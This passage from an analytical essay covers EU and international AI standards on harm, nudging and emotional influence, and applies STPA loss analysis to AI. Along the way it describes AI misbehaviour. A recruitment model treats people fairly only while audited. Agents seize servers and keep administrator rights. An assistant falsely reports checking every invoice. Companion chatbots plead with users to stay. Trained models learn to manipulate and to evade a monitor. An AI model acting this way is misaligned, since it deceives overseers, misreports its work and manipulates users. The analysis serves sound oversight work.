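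Annex C of the draft covers how protection varies between rights and how providers should set acceptability criteria for interferences with those rights. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements, but other standards may rely on it. *prEN 18286*, a draft quality management standard published by the Greek standards body ELOT, refers to the same material, under its earlier label of Annex F, for the scope and strength of rights.

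The distinction is hard to combine with a definition of risk based on probability. For example, a tax authority might lawfully use an AI system to search bank records. The system interferes with taxpayers' privacy every time it works properly, so the probability of "harm" is 100%. No safeguard can reduce that probability without stopping the search. The only useful questions are how severe the interference is and whether it is justified, and lawyers already have a test for answering them.

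An absolute right creates the opposite problem, because no rate of degrading treatment is acceptable, but testing cannot show that the rate is zero. Even after 3,000 tests without an incident, the true rate could still be 0.1%. A press that severs a hand once in 12,500 years can count as safe, but a company could hardly defend a care robot on the grounds that it humiliates a patient only that often. A sensible reading is that providers may never accept interference with such a right in exchange for some benefit, and must keep reducing the chance that it happens by accident.

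*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing large online platforms, counts only potential *infringement*, meaning unjustified interference, as a risk to rights. Under this definition, the tax authority's lawful search would pose no risk to rights. This avoids the odd result of a product that does harm whenever it works, but it lets a company leave out of the assessment any interference it believes is justified. The draft's approach therefore seems better, provided that the company records its justification separately where an auditor can check it.

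CEN-CENELEC also define *privately enforceable rights*, which private companies have an enhanced legal duty to protect. Some fundamental rights bind only states, but the definition of harm covers all fundamental rights. A company following the draft may therefore have to count an interference with a right as harm even when nobody could sue the company for it.

### Three tests of the new definition

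| | Guide 51 (2014) | BS 8611 (2016) | prEN 18228 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot covertly changes a user's opinion | No harm | Possibly societal harm | Probably harm |
| A model deceives its evaluator | No harm by itself | A listed hazard | No harm by itself |
| Agents take over a company's servers | Doubtful | Probably no harm | Depends on whose rights count |

The retired bus driver who turned against the interest-rate cap had lost neither health nor money, and did not know about the budgeting chatbot's hidden instructions. Under the draft, he was still harmed if the chatbot interfered with one of his rights. The rights it most plausibly interfered with are freedom of thought and the freedom to hold opinions without interference. If it used details of his finances to choose its arguments, his right to the protection of personal data would be easier to invoke.

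The difficulty is that human rights lawyers generally treat the inner part of freedom of thought as absolute. If every covert remark interfered with it, no amount of hidden persuasion would be acceptable, including an advertisement disguised as advice. Courts would probably require more than a few passing remarks before finding an interference, particularly as the evidence so far suggests that covert persuasion has little effect. But an assessor would at least have to consider the question, whereas Guide 51 would exclude the driver's case from the start.

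An assessor might still never examine the chatbot, because the duty to manage risk applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes systems intended to influence referendums, but the provider states the intended purpose. A company that hides its campaign from users has a strong incentive to leave it out of its documents too.

Deceiving an evaluator is different because the evaluator is not the person harmed. Suppose a recruitment model detects that an auditor is testing it for sex discrimination and treats men and women equally until the audit ends. The auditor is left with a false belief, but no fundamental right protects her from being wrong about a product. The rights at stake are those of the women the model later rejects because of their sex. The harm is therefore the discrimination, and the deception is a hazard or part of a hazardous situation.

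That is a reasonable way to classify it, but widening the definition of harm gives the auditor more to look for without helping her find it. The draft relies on *objective evidence*, which it defines as data supporting the existence or truth of something, obtained for example by observation, measurement or testing. The model's behaviour during her visit meets that definition, yet it supports the wrong conclusion. And if the same model lied to her about unfinished paperwork that affected nobody, there would be no harm to record.

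The Hugging Face attack is the hardest of the three cases to count as harm. Under Guide 51, it was already doubtful whether copying code and stealing credentials damaged property. The European draft's introduction includes data among its examples of property, which helps, but unlike Guide 51, the draft doesn't count property damage as harm in itself.

A defender of the draft could reply that nothing has been lost, because Article 17 of the Charter protects property, including intellectual property, as a right. On this argument, agents that take control of a server interfere with its owner's property. This would even improve on Guide 51, because interference requires no detriment. An assessor could record harm even if the agents deleted nothing and the owner never noticed.

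The reply works well if the server belongs to a photographer who runs her business alone, but this is less certain if she has formed a company. CEN-CENELEC define fundamental rights as those "held by every human being", and a *person* as a human being regarded as an individual. On a strict reading, the photographer's company is not protected. But a note in the definition cites the European Convention on Human Rights, whose first protocol protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", which includes companies.

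The reply also makes the drafters' change hard to explain. If any damage to somebody's possessions interferes with a fundamental right, then removing property from the definition changed almost nothing. The drafters may have meant to count only damage serious enough to affect a person's life, such as the loss of a home, but then the photographer's server might not qualify either. They could settle this with one sentence about whether companies' property is covered.

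In practice, the attack would probably count as harm on other grounds. If an agent used one of the stolen credentials to open a user's private account, it would interfere with that user's privacy. But this classification depends on access to personal data, which has little to do with why the attack was alarming. Agents that seized the same servers without touching any personal data would have had the same power to do damage.

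Security standards do not clearly fill the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked for standards on cybersecurity. Under the Act, however, cybersecurity mainly means protecting an AI system from attackers rather than protecting other companies from the system.

### Can rights be weighed by probability and severity?

Critics of the Act's approach argue that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction. In their view, a right sets a limit on what may be done, but a formula that combines probability and severity treats a violation as something to be weighed. In its impact assessment for the Act, the European Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

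Gasiola and colleagues disagree, although they accept that the definition's wording leaves too much open. They note that courts already put a monetary value on some violations. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. That payment compensated one person for a loss, and it does not mean that anyone may transfer data unlawfully if they pay the same amount.

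Their better argument is that an assessor can rank interferences by severity without saying how much worse one is than another, as courts do when they balance privacy against the freedom to run a business. But an assessor can't simply multiply a rank by a probability to calculate risk. Interferences ranked 1, 2 and 3 might have real severities of 1, 2 and 3 or of 1, 10 and 1,000, and the two scales can put the resulting risks in a different order.

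Probability is just as flexible, because it depends on what one counts. If a chatbot had 10 million users who each had one conversation a week, and it unlawfully revealed personal data in one conversation in a million, it would do so about ten times a week.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| It happens in a given conversation | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| It happens to a given user within a year | About 1 in 19,000 |
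| It happens to at least one user within a year | Practically certain |

All three figures describe the same chatbot, which would do this about 520 times a year. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers could choose whichever figure suits them, which they call "risk hacking". Providers could also risk-hack by testing very little. A provider that runs 30 tests and sees no interference can report an observed rate of zero, though the true rate could be much higher. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make it easier to spot providers choosing a convenient figure.

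They also argue that the Act takes a *severity-first* approach, in which an assessor considers the probability of an interference only if its severity is above some threshold. This fits several parts of the Act. For example, the Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, however rarely it might affect anyone badly. A severity-first approach also protects people from rare but terrible outcomes that would look small if their severity were multiplied by their probability.

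The severity-first approach is less suitable for manipulation. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly ending someone's career, with a severity of 1,000, and a 1 in 10 chance of covertly influencing someone's opinion, with a severity of 1. Multiplying probability by severity gives expected risks of 0.01 and 0.1, so the risk from covert influence is ten times higher. Yet with a severity threshold of 100, the assessor never examines it. The wider definition of harm covers what happened to the bus driver, but the assessment may still exclude it, because the effect on him was mild and the seriousness came from the number of people like him.

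Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that small harms can accumulate, and give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. An assessor could account for this by rating the severity of the whole campaign as well as that of a single remark. The draft's definition allows this, since harm includes damage to the health of "groups of persons" and interference can be "societal", but it doesn't explain how to decide when many mild interferences become a severe one.

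### Who sets the acceptable level?

CEN-CENELEC leave it to the provider to judge what risk is acceptable according to "the current values of society", as in Guide 51. A company that sells recruitment software would therefore have to work out how much risk of unfair rejection society accepts, even though it earns more if it sets that level higher.

Manufacturers of power presses have a similar conflict of interest, but they also have accident statistics, decades of detailed standards and customers who do not want injured staff. If an applicant is wrongly rejected, the applicant and the recruitment firm's customers may never find out. The legal conditions also differ. If only a law can authorise interference with a right, a company cannot make that interference acceptable by setting a threshold in a risk management file.

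The drafters seem to address this through procedure. The draft has separate clauses on management's policy for setting criteria, the process for setting them, and staff competence, and an annex on the evidence behind the criteria. CEN-CENELEC describe consultation as a useful way to include different views, and suggest that charities, lawyers or ombudspersons can act as proxies for people likely to be affected. They also define vulnerable groups broadly, to include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, which would often cover job applicants.

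Consultation should help a company notice interferences with rights that it would otherwise miss, but it is less likely to change the behaviour of a company that has noticed them and prefers not to act. Many people working on high-risk AI also do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to interviews with providers, deployers and experts by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

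Supporters of leaving the decision to providers can point out that the Act does the same. Its requirements are deliberately open-ended, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), so that providers have to judge the level of risk and take suitable measures. A single number would also make little sense for both a recruitment tool and an exam-marking system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe’s proposed AI Act*, considered the original proposal's requirement for providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. They discussed reasonableness as a principle for deciding when a provider has done enough.

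As a middle course, the legislator could rule out some outcomes and let providers decide the rest. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes estimating the size of a risk and then weighing an application's benefits against its detriments. If the provider estimates the risk, somebody else could weigh the benefits and detriments, or at least publish examples of the conclusions providers should reach. Without such examples, two companies could follow the standard and still reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

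### Private bodies and public rights

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their harmonised standards have legal effects. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the two bodies were writing the AI standards. It argued that large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public had a right to know who the committee's experts worked for, since the standards would affect fundamental rights.

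The European Commission answered that it checks standards before they take legal effect. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission assesses each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. It had already ruled that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not suit the Act's quality management requirement, partly because of how the standard defines "risk".

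The Commission cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but admitted that it holds no official statistics on membership and cannot see which companies the experts work for. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because an engineer whose employer pays for the work can attend many more meetings than a volunteer. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

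The people behind prEN 18228 are more mixed than the complaint might suggest. According to the Commission, an organisation representing small businesses leads the responsible working group. AI Standards Hub lists James Gealy of SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk, as the project's co-leader. The Commission also argues that industry expertise is necessary because companies have to be able to use the standard. That is a good argument about test methods, but a weaker one about how much interference with a right is acceptable, because deciding that does not require technical knowledge.

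The draft standard prEN 18228 may conflict with the Commission's review checklist. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence. The draft has companies set their own acceptability criteria and includes a clause on staff competence. The reviewers can hardly apply the checklist literally, since the Act itself requires a risk management *system*, but they will have to decide whether criteria chosen by each provider are objective enough.

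The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of the standards is meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to push standards bodies towards greater transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). These findings answer the complaint about the Commission's conduct, but they do not settle the political question of whether a private committee should define interference with fundamental rights at all.

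### The timetable

The standards are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

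JTC 21 finished its working draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, began on 7 May 2026. In Germany, *AI Risk Management* was open for comments from 11 September to 11 November. The Slovenian standards catalogue lists a publication date of 30 March 2027.

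There may be little opportunity to change the definition of harm before then. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards with a positive enquiry result can skip the final vote. In that case, the committee deals with comments in the next version. A national body that wants to restore property to the definition, or to make clear that companies' property counts, might therefore see the first edition published without the change.

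The delay was one of the reasons the EU amended the Act in 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2028. If the standard appears on time, providers of recruitment systems will have about eight months to apply it. The standard gives them a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed and cited it, so the useful period may be shorter.

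## Standards on nudging and emotional influence

Even under the wider definition in prEN 18228, an assessor has to find harm first. A standard could instead set rules for how products influence people, so that a company has to account for that influence even if nobody ends up worse off. Standards bodies have been trying to do this since 2017, mostly under the heading of *nudging*.

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, which popularised the term, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of a *choice architecture* (the way options are presented) that changes people's behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023) gives the example of organ donation. Countries that register people as donors unless they object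 have far more donors than countries where people must sign up, even though people have the same two options in both and only the default differs.

Designers plan most nudges of this kind. Ganapini and Panai point out that an AI system that adapts to its users can arrive at nudges nobody planned and use different ones on different people.

### From a deleted European project to ISO/IEC 25029

JTC 21 took up the subject first. BSI's proposal, *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 N 148 AI-enhanced Nudging*, called for a standard to help protect "the freewill of individuals". It argued that EU laws on personal data and unfair commercial practices already apply to nudges, but that nudges are too subtle and widespread for authorities to enforce those laws easily.

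The European project ended on 24 October 2022. Genorma's catalogue entry, *AI-enhanced nudging*, marks it "Project deleted" and gives no reason. BSI also announced a second ballot on the same text, this time for "parallel development" in Europe and internationally. ISO/IEC started the international project, ISO/IEC 25029, in April 2024, and a parallel European project followed that December.

Voting on the committee draft closed on 31 October 2025, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*. The text became a draft international standard in 2026 and went out for enquiry in June, with comments due to ISO/IEC by 7 September. ISO's catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, still lists the draft in the enquiry phase and gives no result.

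A successful vote would not give the ISO/IEC draft the legal force that JTC 21 wants for prEN 18228. An Estonian catalogue entry for the draft's European edition lists no EU directive or regulation that the edition supports, so companies would adopt the standard by choice or because a customer insisted.

### Detecting nudges and declaring neutrality

ISO publishes the draft's abstract, and DIN offers the contents list free as *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The definitions, the criteria for detecting nudges and the wording of the threshold are only in the paid text, which costs from €76.70. The clause headings in the contents list give a fair outline of the method.

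Under the draft, a company first describes the AI system, its scope and its goals. It then follows a process for detecting nudges and analyzes the choice architecture, with a figure showing different perspectives on the same set of choices. Later clauses cover multidisciplinary risk identification, ethical foresight, an ethics risk assessment, a "threshold of ethical neutrality" and a declaration of ethical neutrality. The last two clauses cover monitoring and mitigation. The draft also has a table of positive and negative nudges, so it evidently does not treat every nudge as a fault.

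The threshold clause takes up less than a page, compared with about three pages for choice architecture. A clause that short may well contain wording for the assessor to interpret rather than a measurement. The headings also don't show whether the company or an outside auditor makes the declaration.

Ganapini and Panai's framework is probably the best free guide to what "ethical neutrality" means. StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* lists Panai as convenor of the JTC 21 working group responsible for the European edition. The draft may still use the phrase differently. The framework is meant to keep a system that uses nudges in a state of "moral neutrality". It defines an ethical risk as any situation likely to lead away from the intended ethical goal, which is closer to ISO 31000's deviation from objectives than to Guide 51's probability of injury.

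Ganapini and Panai do not consider nudging wrong in itself, but think it becomes a problem when combined with other risk factors, such as users who are too young to judge what they see. If the draft takes the same approach, a company would have to identify and analyse nudges even where they cause no harm, but could still release the product if the risk stayed within the threshold. This would be less strict than a ban on manipulation, but it would avoid the harm threshold in Article 5 of the AI Act.

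### IEEE's standards on nudging and empathy

IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes its own standards, started earlier. In June 2017 it approved a project, P7008, to develop the *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017). The project's authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021. More than nine years after approval, IEEE still lists the project as active but has not published a standard from it.

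The published standard is IEEE 7014, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), which is free to download. It covers systems that can, in the IEEE working group's words, "identify, quantify, respond to, or simulate" emotions and cognitive states, and one of its purposes is to protect users from exploitation. A 55-page companion, IEEE 7014.1, *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), followed in June 2026. It applies to general-purpose AI products marketed as companions, assistants, "empathic partners" and the like.

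| | ISO/IEC 25029 | IEEE P7008 | IEEE 7014 and 7014.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nudges enhanced by AI | Systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means" | Systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions |
| Main demand | Detect nudges, assess their ethical risk, declare neutrality | Follow set design processes and produce documents as evidence | Follow ethical guidance from development to decommissioning |
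| Status in December 2026 | Draft | Unfinished project | Published in 2024 and 2026 |

P7008's documentation requirement would be the easiest of these for an auditor to check, because the auditor would only need to confirm that the documents exist. But a company could produce every document and still release a manipulative product.

### A cancellation screen and a chatbot that pleads

Suppose a companion app costs €10 a month. One user opens the cancellation screen and finds a large orange button to keep her plan and a small grey link to end it. Another user types goodnight to his companion, which replies that the evenings are very long without him and asks him to stay a little longer.

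The vocabulary of nudging describes the screen well. The screen has two options, and an assessor can compare their size and colour and count the clicks each one takes. The examples in the ISO/IEC draft include nudges on subscription management and account deletion, so the draft was clearly written with such screens in mind.

If every customer sees the same orange button, though, the nudge has nothing to do with AI. The original European proposal expressly excluded nudges that designers build into a fixed interface, on the grounds that it is clear who is responsible for them. The scope of BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging* no longer contains that exclusion, but the standard still covers only nudges that AI enhances. If an app used AI to pick the most effective screen for each customer, the standard would require its nudges to be analysed. It would probably not require this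 if the most effective screen were fixed in the app's code for everybody, although consumer law would apply in both cases.

The chatbot's plea is harder to describe as a presentation of options. The user can close the app at any time, and the chatbot has not hidden the exit or changed the price. None of the draft's twelve example figures mentions a conversation in its title. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) distinguish such pleas from generic nudges because they appeal to particular emotions, come after the user says he is leaving, and try to override that decision.

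De Freitas and colleagues tested how often companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional manipulation. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two coders found emotional manipulation in 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish.

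One experiment then tested the tactics on 1,161 participants, who chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| She needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
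| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| The user has not answered her | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| She grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| She has one more thing to tell them | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie hinted at something more to tell, and anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. The participants were paid and had known Jessie for 15 minutes, so the effect could be quite different on someone who has been attached for a year.

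An assessor working from Guide 51 would have nothing to record, because spending an extra 26 seconds with Jessie when it acts needy does not injure anyone. A standard on conduct works better here because the assessor can count how often a companion responds to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay.

The IEEE documents fit the chatbot better than the ISO/IEC draft does, because a companion that claims to be lonely is simulating an emotion. The scope of the newer one, 7014.1, depends on how a product is marketed. Replika calls itself "The AI companion who cares", which brings it within the scope. PolyBuzz advertises "AI character chats" and Talkie an "AI-Powered Universe", so on those slogans alone, the makers of the two apps with the most manipulative farewells might claim that the document doesn't cover them. It would be harder for them to claim this about the 2024 standard, because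 its scope depends on what a system can do.

### Influence that nobody designed

The companion's plea could have at least three origins. The operator may have told the model to keep users talking. On apps with user-made characters, a user may have written a clingy character. Or the model may have learned to plead in training, either because pleading worked or because the training data included stories in which lovers beg each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives are behind the tactics, and the absence of these tactics in Flourish's replies supports this view, but auditors cannot identify the origin from replies alone.

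There is good evidence that training alone can make a model manipulative. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2025) reports that language models trained to earn good ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive without being asked to. The models could also learn to manipulate only susceptible users and behave normally with everyone else.

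Whether "nudge" covers such behaviour depends on the definition. IEEE used to define nudges for P7008 as suggestions or manipulations "designed to influence the behavior or emotions of a user". Read strictly, this excludes a plea that nobody designed. The current description doesn't require the influence to be designed, and refers to systems that influence behaviour "adaptively". This change fits the organisers' earlier call for members, IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, which describes systems that choose whom to nudge and learn from which nudges work.

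Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge by its effects, so their definition can include influence that a system has learned, even though the word "architecture" suggests an architect. The European proposal went further, excluding fixed nudges built in by a designer and keeping those that AI enhances. ISO/IEC 25029 also seems to cover learned influence. Its abstract mentions requirements for "designing" nudges, but a company would hardly need a process for detecting nudges if it had designed them all itself.

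Finding these behaviors is the more serious difficulty. A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is easier to test than the budgeting chatbot's learned tendency to recommend loans, because anyone can write a plain reply for comparison, as De Freitas and colleagues did for their control group. A committee could require companies to simulate a few hundred farewells and report how often the chatbot tries to prolong the conversation.

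Such a test would work only if the simulated users resembled vulnerable ones. By the rule of three, Flourish's 200 clean replies put an upper limit of about 1.5% on its rate of manipulative replies, but only for users like the cheerful ones GPT-4o played. Suppose another app had 10 million users and pleaded only with the loneliest 2%, or 200,000 people. A test with cheerful simulated users would miss this, whether it used 200 of them or 20,000.

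Using the test as a training target would also be risky. Williams and colleagues tried having a second language model veto manipulative conversations during training. This did not always work, and it sometimes encouraged manipulation that was harder to detect. A companion penalised for using six listed tactics might similarly learn one that is not on the list.

### Can a choice be presented neutrally?

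The standard objection to "ethical neutrality" is that no presentation is neutral. One button on a cancellation screen has to come first. A country needs a default for people who never fill in the organ donation form, and even requiring everyone to answer pushes some people into a decision they would rather avoid. If a declaration of neutrality means that the product does not influence the choice, no company can honestly sign one.

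This objection seems right about the word, but it doesn't follow that all presentations are equally bad. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, the companion app shows each of three cancellation screens to 10,000 people who have clicked "manage my plan".

| Screen | People who cancel |
|---|---|
| Two equal buttons, "cancel" first | 7,200 |
| Two equal buttons, "keep" first | 7,000 |
| Large orange "keep" button, small grey "cancel" link | 5,600 |

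Neither plain screen is neutral, and there is no fact about how many people would cancel without any screen. But switching the order changes 200 decisions, while the orange button changes at least 1,400. The company has to choose some order, so it can't avoid an effect of a few hundred decisions, but it could easily leave out the orange button. A committee could set a limit on how far the screen in use may differ from plain alternatives, and an auditor could check it.

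The comparison measures how strong a nudge is, not whether it is wrong. A default that increases organ donor numbers may be as strong as the orange button, and most people would welcome it. One way to tell acceptable nudges from wrong ones is to check what people do afterwards. If 1,000 of the 1,400 come back within a month to cancel, the button mostly delayed a decision they had already made. If nearly all of them keep using the app, the company has a better defence, though some may have forgotten they are paying. The repeated goodbyes to Jessie are similar evidence against the pleas.

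Disclosure is easier, since the app could state in its settings that companions may ask users to stay. This would not necessarily weaken the effect. Open argument worked better than covert argument in the experiment on basic income, and a lonely user may stay even if he knows why the companion is asking. But disclosure would let him choose a different app. An auditor could also compare a statement such as "Our companions ask one user in four to stay after a goodbye" with the companion's replies, which is not possible with a declaration of ethical neutrality.

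## Starting from losses, impacts or named risks instead of harm

Standards on nudging and emulated empathy each deal with one kind of influence. Other approaches are broader. Like Guide 51, they start from something bad that could happen, but they don't rely on its definition of harm. Some safety engineers ask stakeholders to name the losses they will not accept. ISO/IEC and the OECD look at impacts on people and society, and the EU lists specific risks for the most capable AI models.

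### Losses that stakeholders will not accept

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT as a method for finding hazards. Engineers use it mainly in aviation, defence and the car industry. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as involving "something of value to stakeholders". Its examples include death, pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information, and stakeholders can add any other loss they find unacceptable. A false belief can therefore be a loss if a stakeholder finds it unacceptable.

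In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions and that designers can and should prevent. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flight is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Similarly, the hazard of a power press would be the ram moving while a hand is between the dies, whereas under Guide 51 the hazard is the moving ram itself.

The method also doesn't use Guide 51's formula for risk, which combines probability and severity. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, instead defines risk by how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints. This is useful for power-seeking because nobody can supply the probability.

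### A short analysis of an assistant that misreports its work

The assistant from earlier checked 310 of an accountant's 400 invoices against a bank statement and reported that it had checked all 400. Suppose the firm sent these invoices to customers, and nobody follows up on unpaid ones once the accountant closes the month's accounts.

In the first of STPA's four steps, the stakeholders name their losses. The firm's owner names money that customers owe and never pay. The accountant names signing accounts that nobody has checked, which would not count as harm under Guide 51. Both losses can result from one hazard, closing the accounts while they contain unchecked invoices. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the firm must not close its accounts until somebody or something has checked every invoice.

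The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The accountant is at the top, the assistant below her and the invoices at the bottom. Commands go down and feedback comes up. The accountant can send a batch back, carry out spot checks or close the accounts. Leveson and Thomas point out that simply drawing the diagram can expose a flaw, and here it shows that the accountant's only routine feedback about the assistant is the assistant's own report.

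The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which they describe as provably complete.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The accountant does not send the batch back when 90 invoices are unchecked |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | She closes the accounts when 90 invoices are unchecked |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | She sends the batch back after closing the accounts |
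| It stops too soon or lasts too long | She ends her spot checks before reaching any of the 90 |

These examples describe the true state of the invoices, not what the accountant believes about them. Her beliefs come in at the fourth step, where the analyst looks for reasons a careful person would give an unsafe command. In STPA, a controller acts on a *process model*, their picture of what is going on, and the accountant's is wrong because the feedback was false. She might also send the batch back, and the assistant might repeat its report without doing any more work. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure "does not assume obedience", or accurate feedback.

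The analysis leads to a requirement that the accounting software keep its own log of which invoices the assistant has compared with the statement, in a place the assistant cannot edit, and refuse to close the month if any are missing. An auditor could test this by deleting ten entries from a copy of the log and trying to close the month. The assistant might still learn to open every invoice without comparing anything, and the team would then have to repeat the analysis to account for that.

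Nobody has had to decide whether the assistant malfunctioned, whether its specification was inadequate or whether it meant to deceive anyone. But the requirement protects only these accounts, so if the same assistant also reports on stock levels, somebody has to analyse that task too.

### Applications to advanced AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of reasons why people might lose control of an AI system, which engineers can use as prompts in the fourth step. Several involve deception. A model might behave well in tests but pursue other goals when it is unlikely to be caught, or hide what it can do so that its developer chooses safeguards that are too weak. It might also reject a genuine command by claiming that the sender is an impostor. Other reasons involve human decisions, such as a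 company depending on a system too much to switch it off, or a government relaxing its rules after a few lucky years without an accident.

Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to scan chats for bomb threats, and found that many of the table's rows applied. This is modest evidence, since they invented both the table and the case. The table covers only one simple arrangement, in which people directly control a system that contains AI. It leaves out interactions between agents, so it would not cover the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board.

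*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of the six losses it lists is the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. An assessor using this list can record an agent's second administrator account as a hazard without first connecting it to a harm such as an injured patient or a collapsed bank.

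One unsafe control action they describe is an oversight team shutting an agent down only after it has produced dangerous output. The causes they give include a slow approval procedure and a warning that sits in a queue. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June, and it didn't require any component to break. Staff let a test continue after an alert, and its agents kept their administrator rights for nine days.

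Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They found four important tasks with no named person or team responsible, including pausing or restricting a system. One named person or team could expand a deployment, but they found none with the authority to shrink it. They accept that companies may have assigned these tasks internally without saying so.

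A third method, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can build up into an accident, drew attention to code review. The agent's explanation arrives with its code, so a reviewer tends to confirm what the agent says it did and may not examine the code independently. That would make a misleading explanation more effective. But this method assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to evade its reviewers.

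### Who writes the list of losses?

The main criticism of starting from losses is that the list of losses has no natural limits. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same documents. The choice of stakeholders matters even more. If only managers of the travel insurer attend the first meeting, they might list "payouts above budget" as a loss and leave out customers giving up valid claims. Under that list, the assistant that falsely refuses claims would help prevent a loss.

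Leveson and Thomas partly answer this by allowing government regulations or customers to define the losses too. A standards committee could also publish a minimum list that every company has to use and include wrongly refused claims on it. This seems the right solution, but the committee would again have to argue about what counts as harm, even if its list were longer than Guide 51's.

Another complaint is that STPA does not tell a company which hazard to deal with first. Its users can rank the losses and trace each hazard to them, but two hazards that lead to the same loss get the same rank even if one is a thousand times more likely. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because estimates based on public information would look more precise than they are. That is a good reason for researchers outside a company, but a company with its own incident records should be able to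 make better estimates.

It is also unclear how much more STPA finds than older methods. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas reported that in every comparison it had found all the causes the older methods found, and many more. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 paper, writing that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. The best she cites involved a fertiliser plant that had suffered a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that contributed to the fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the flaw with less than half the people and half the time. This is encouraging, but it covers only one plant and did not test STPA on a system that tries to get round its controls.

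### Safety as a set of constraints

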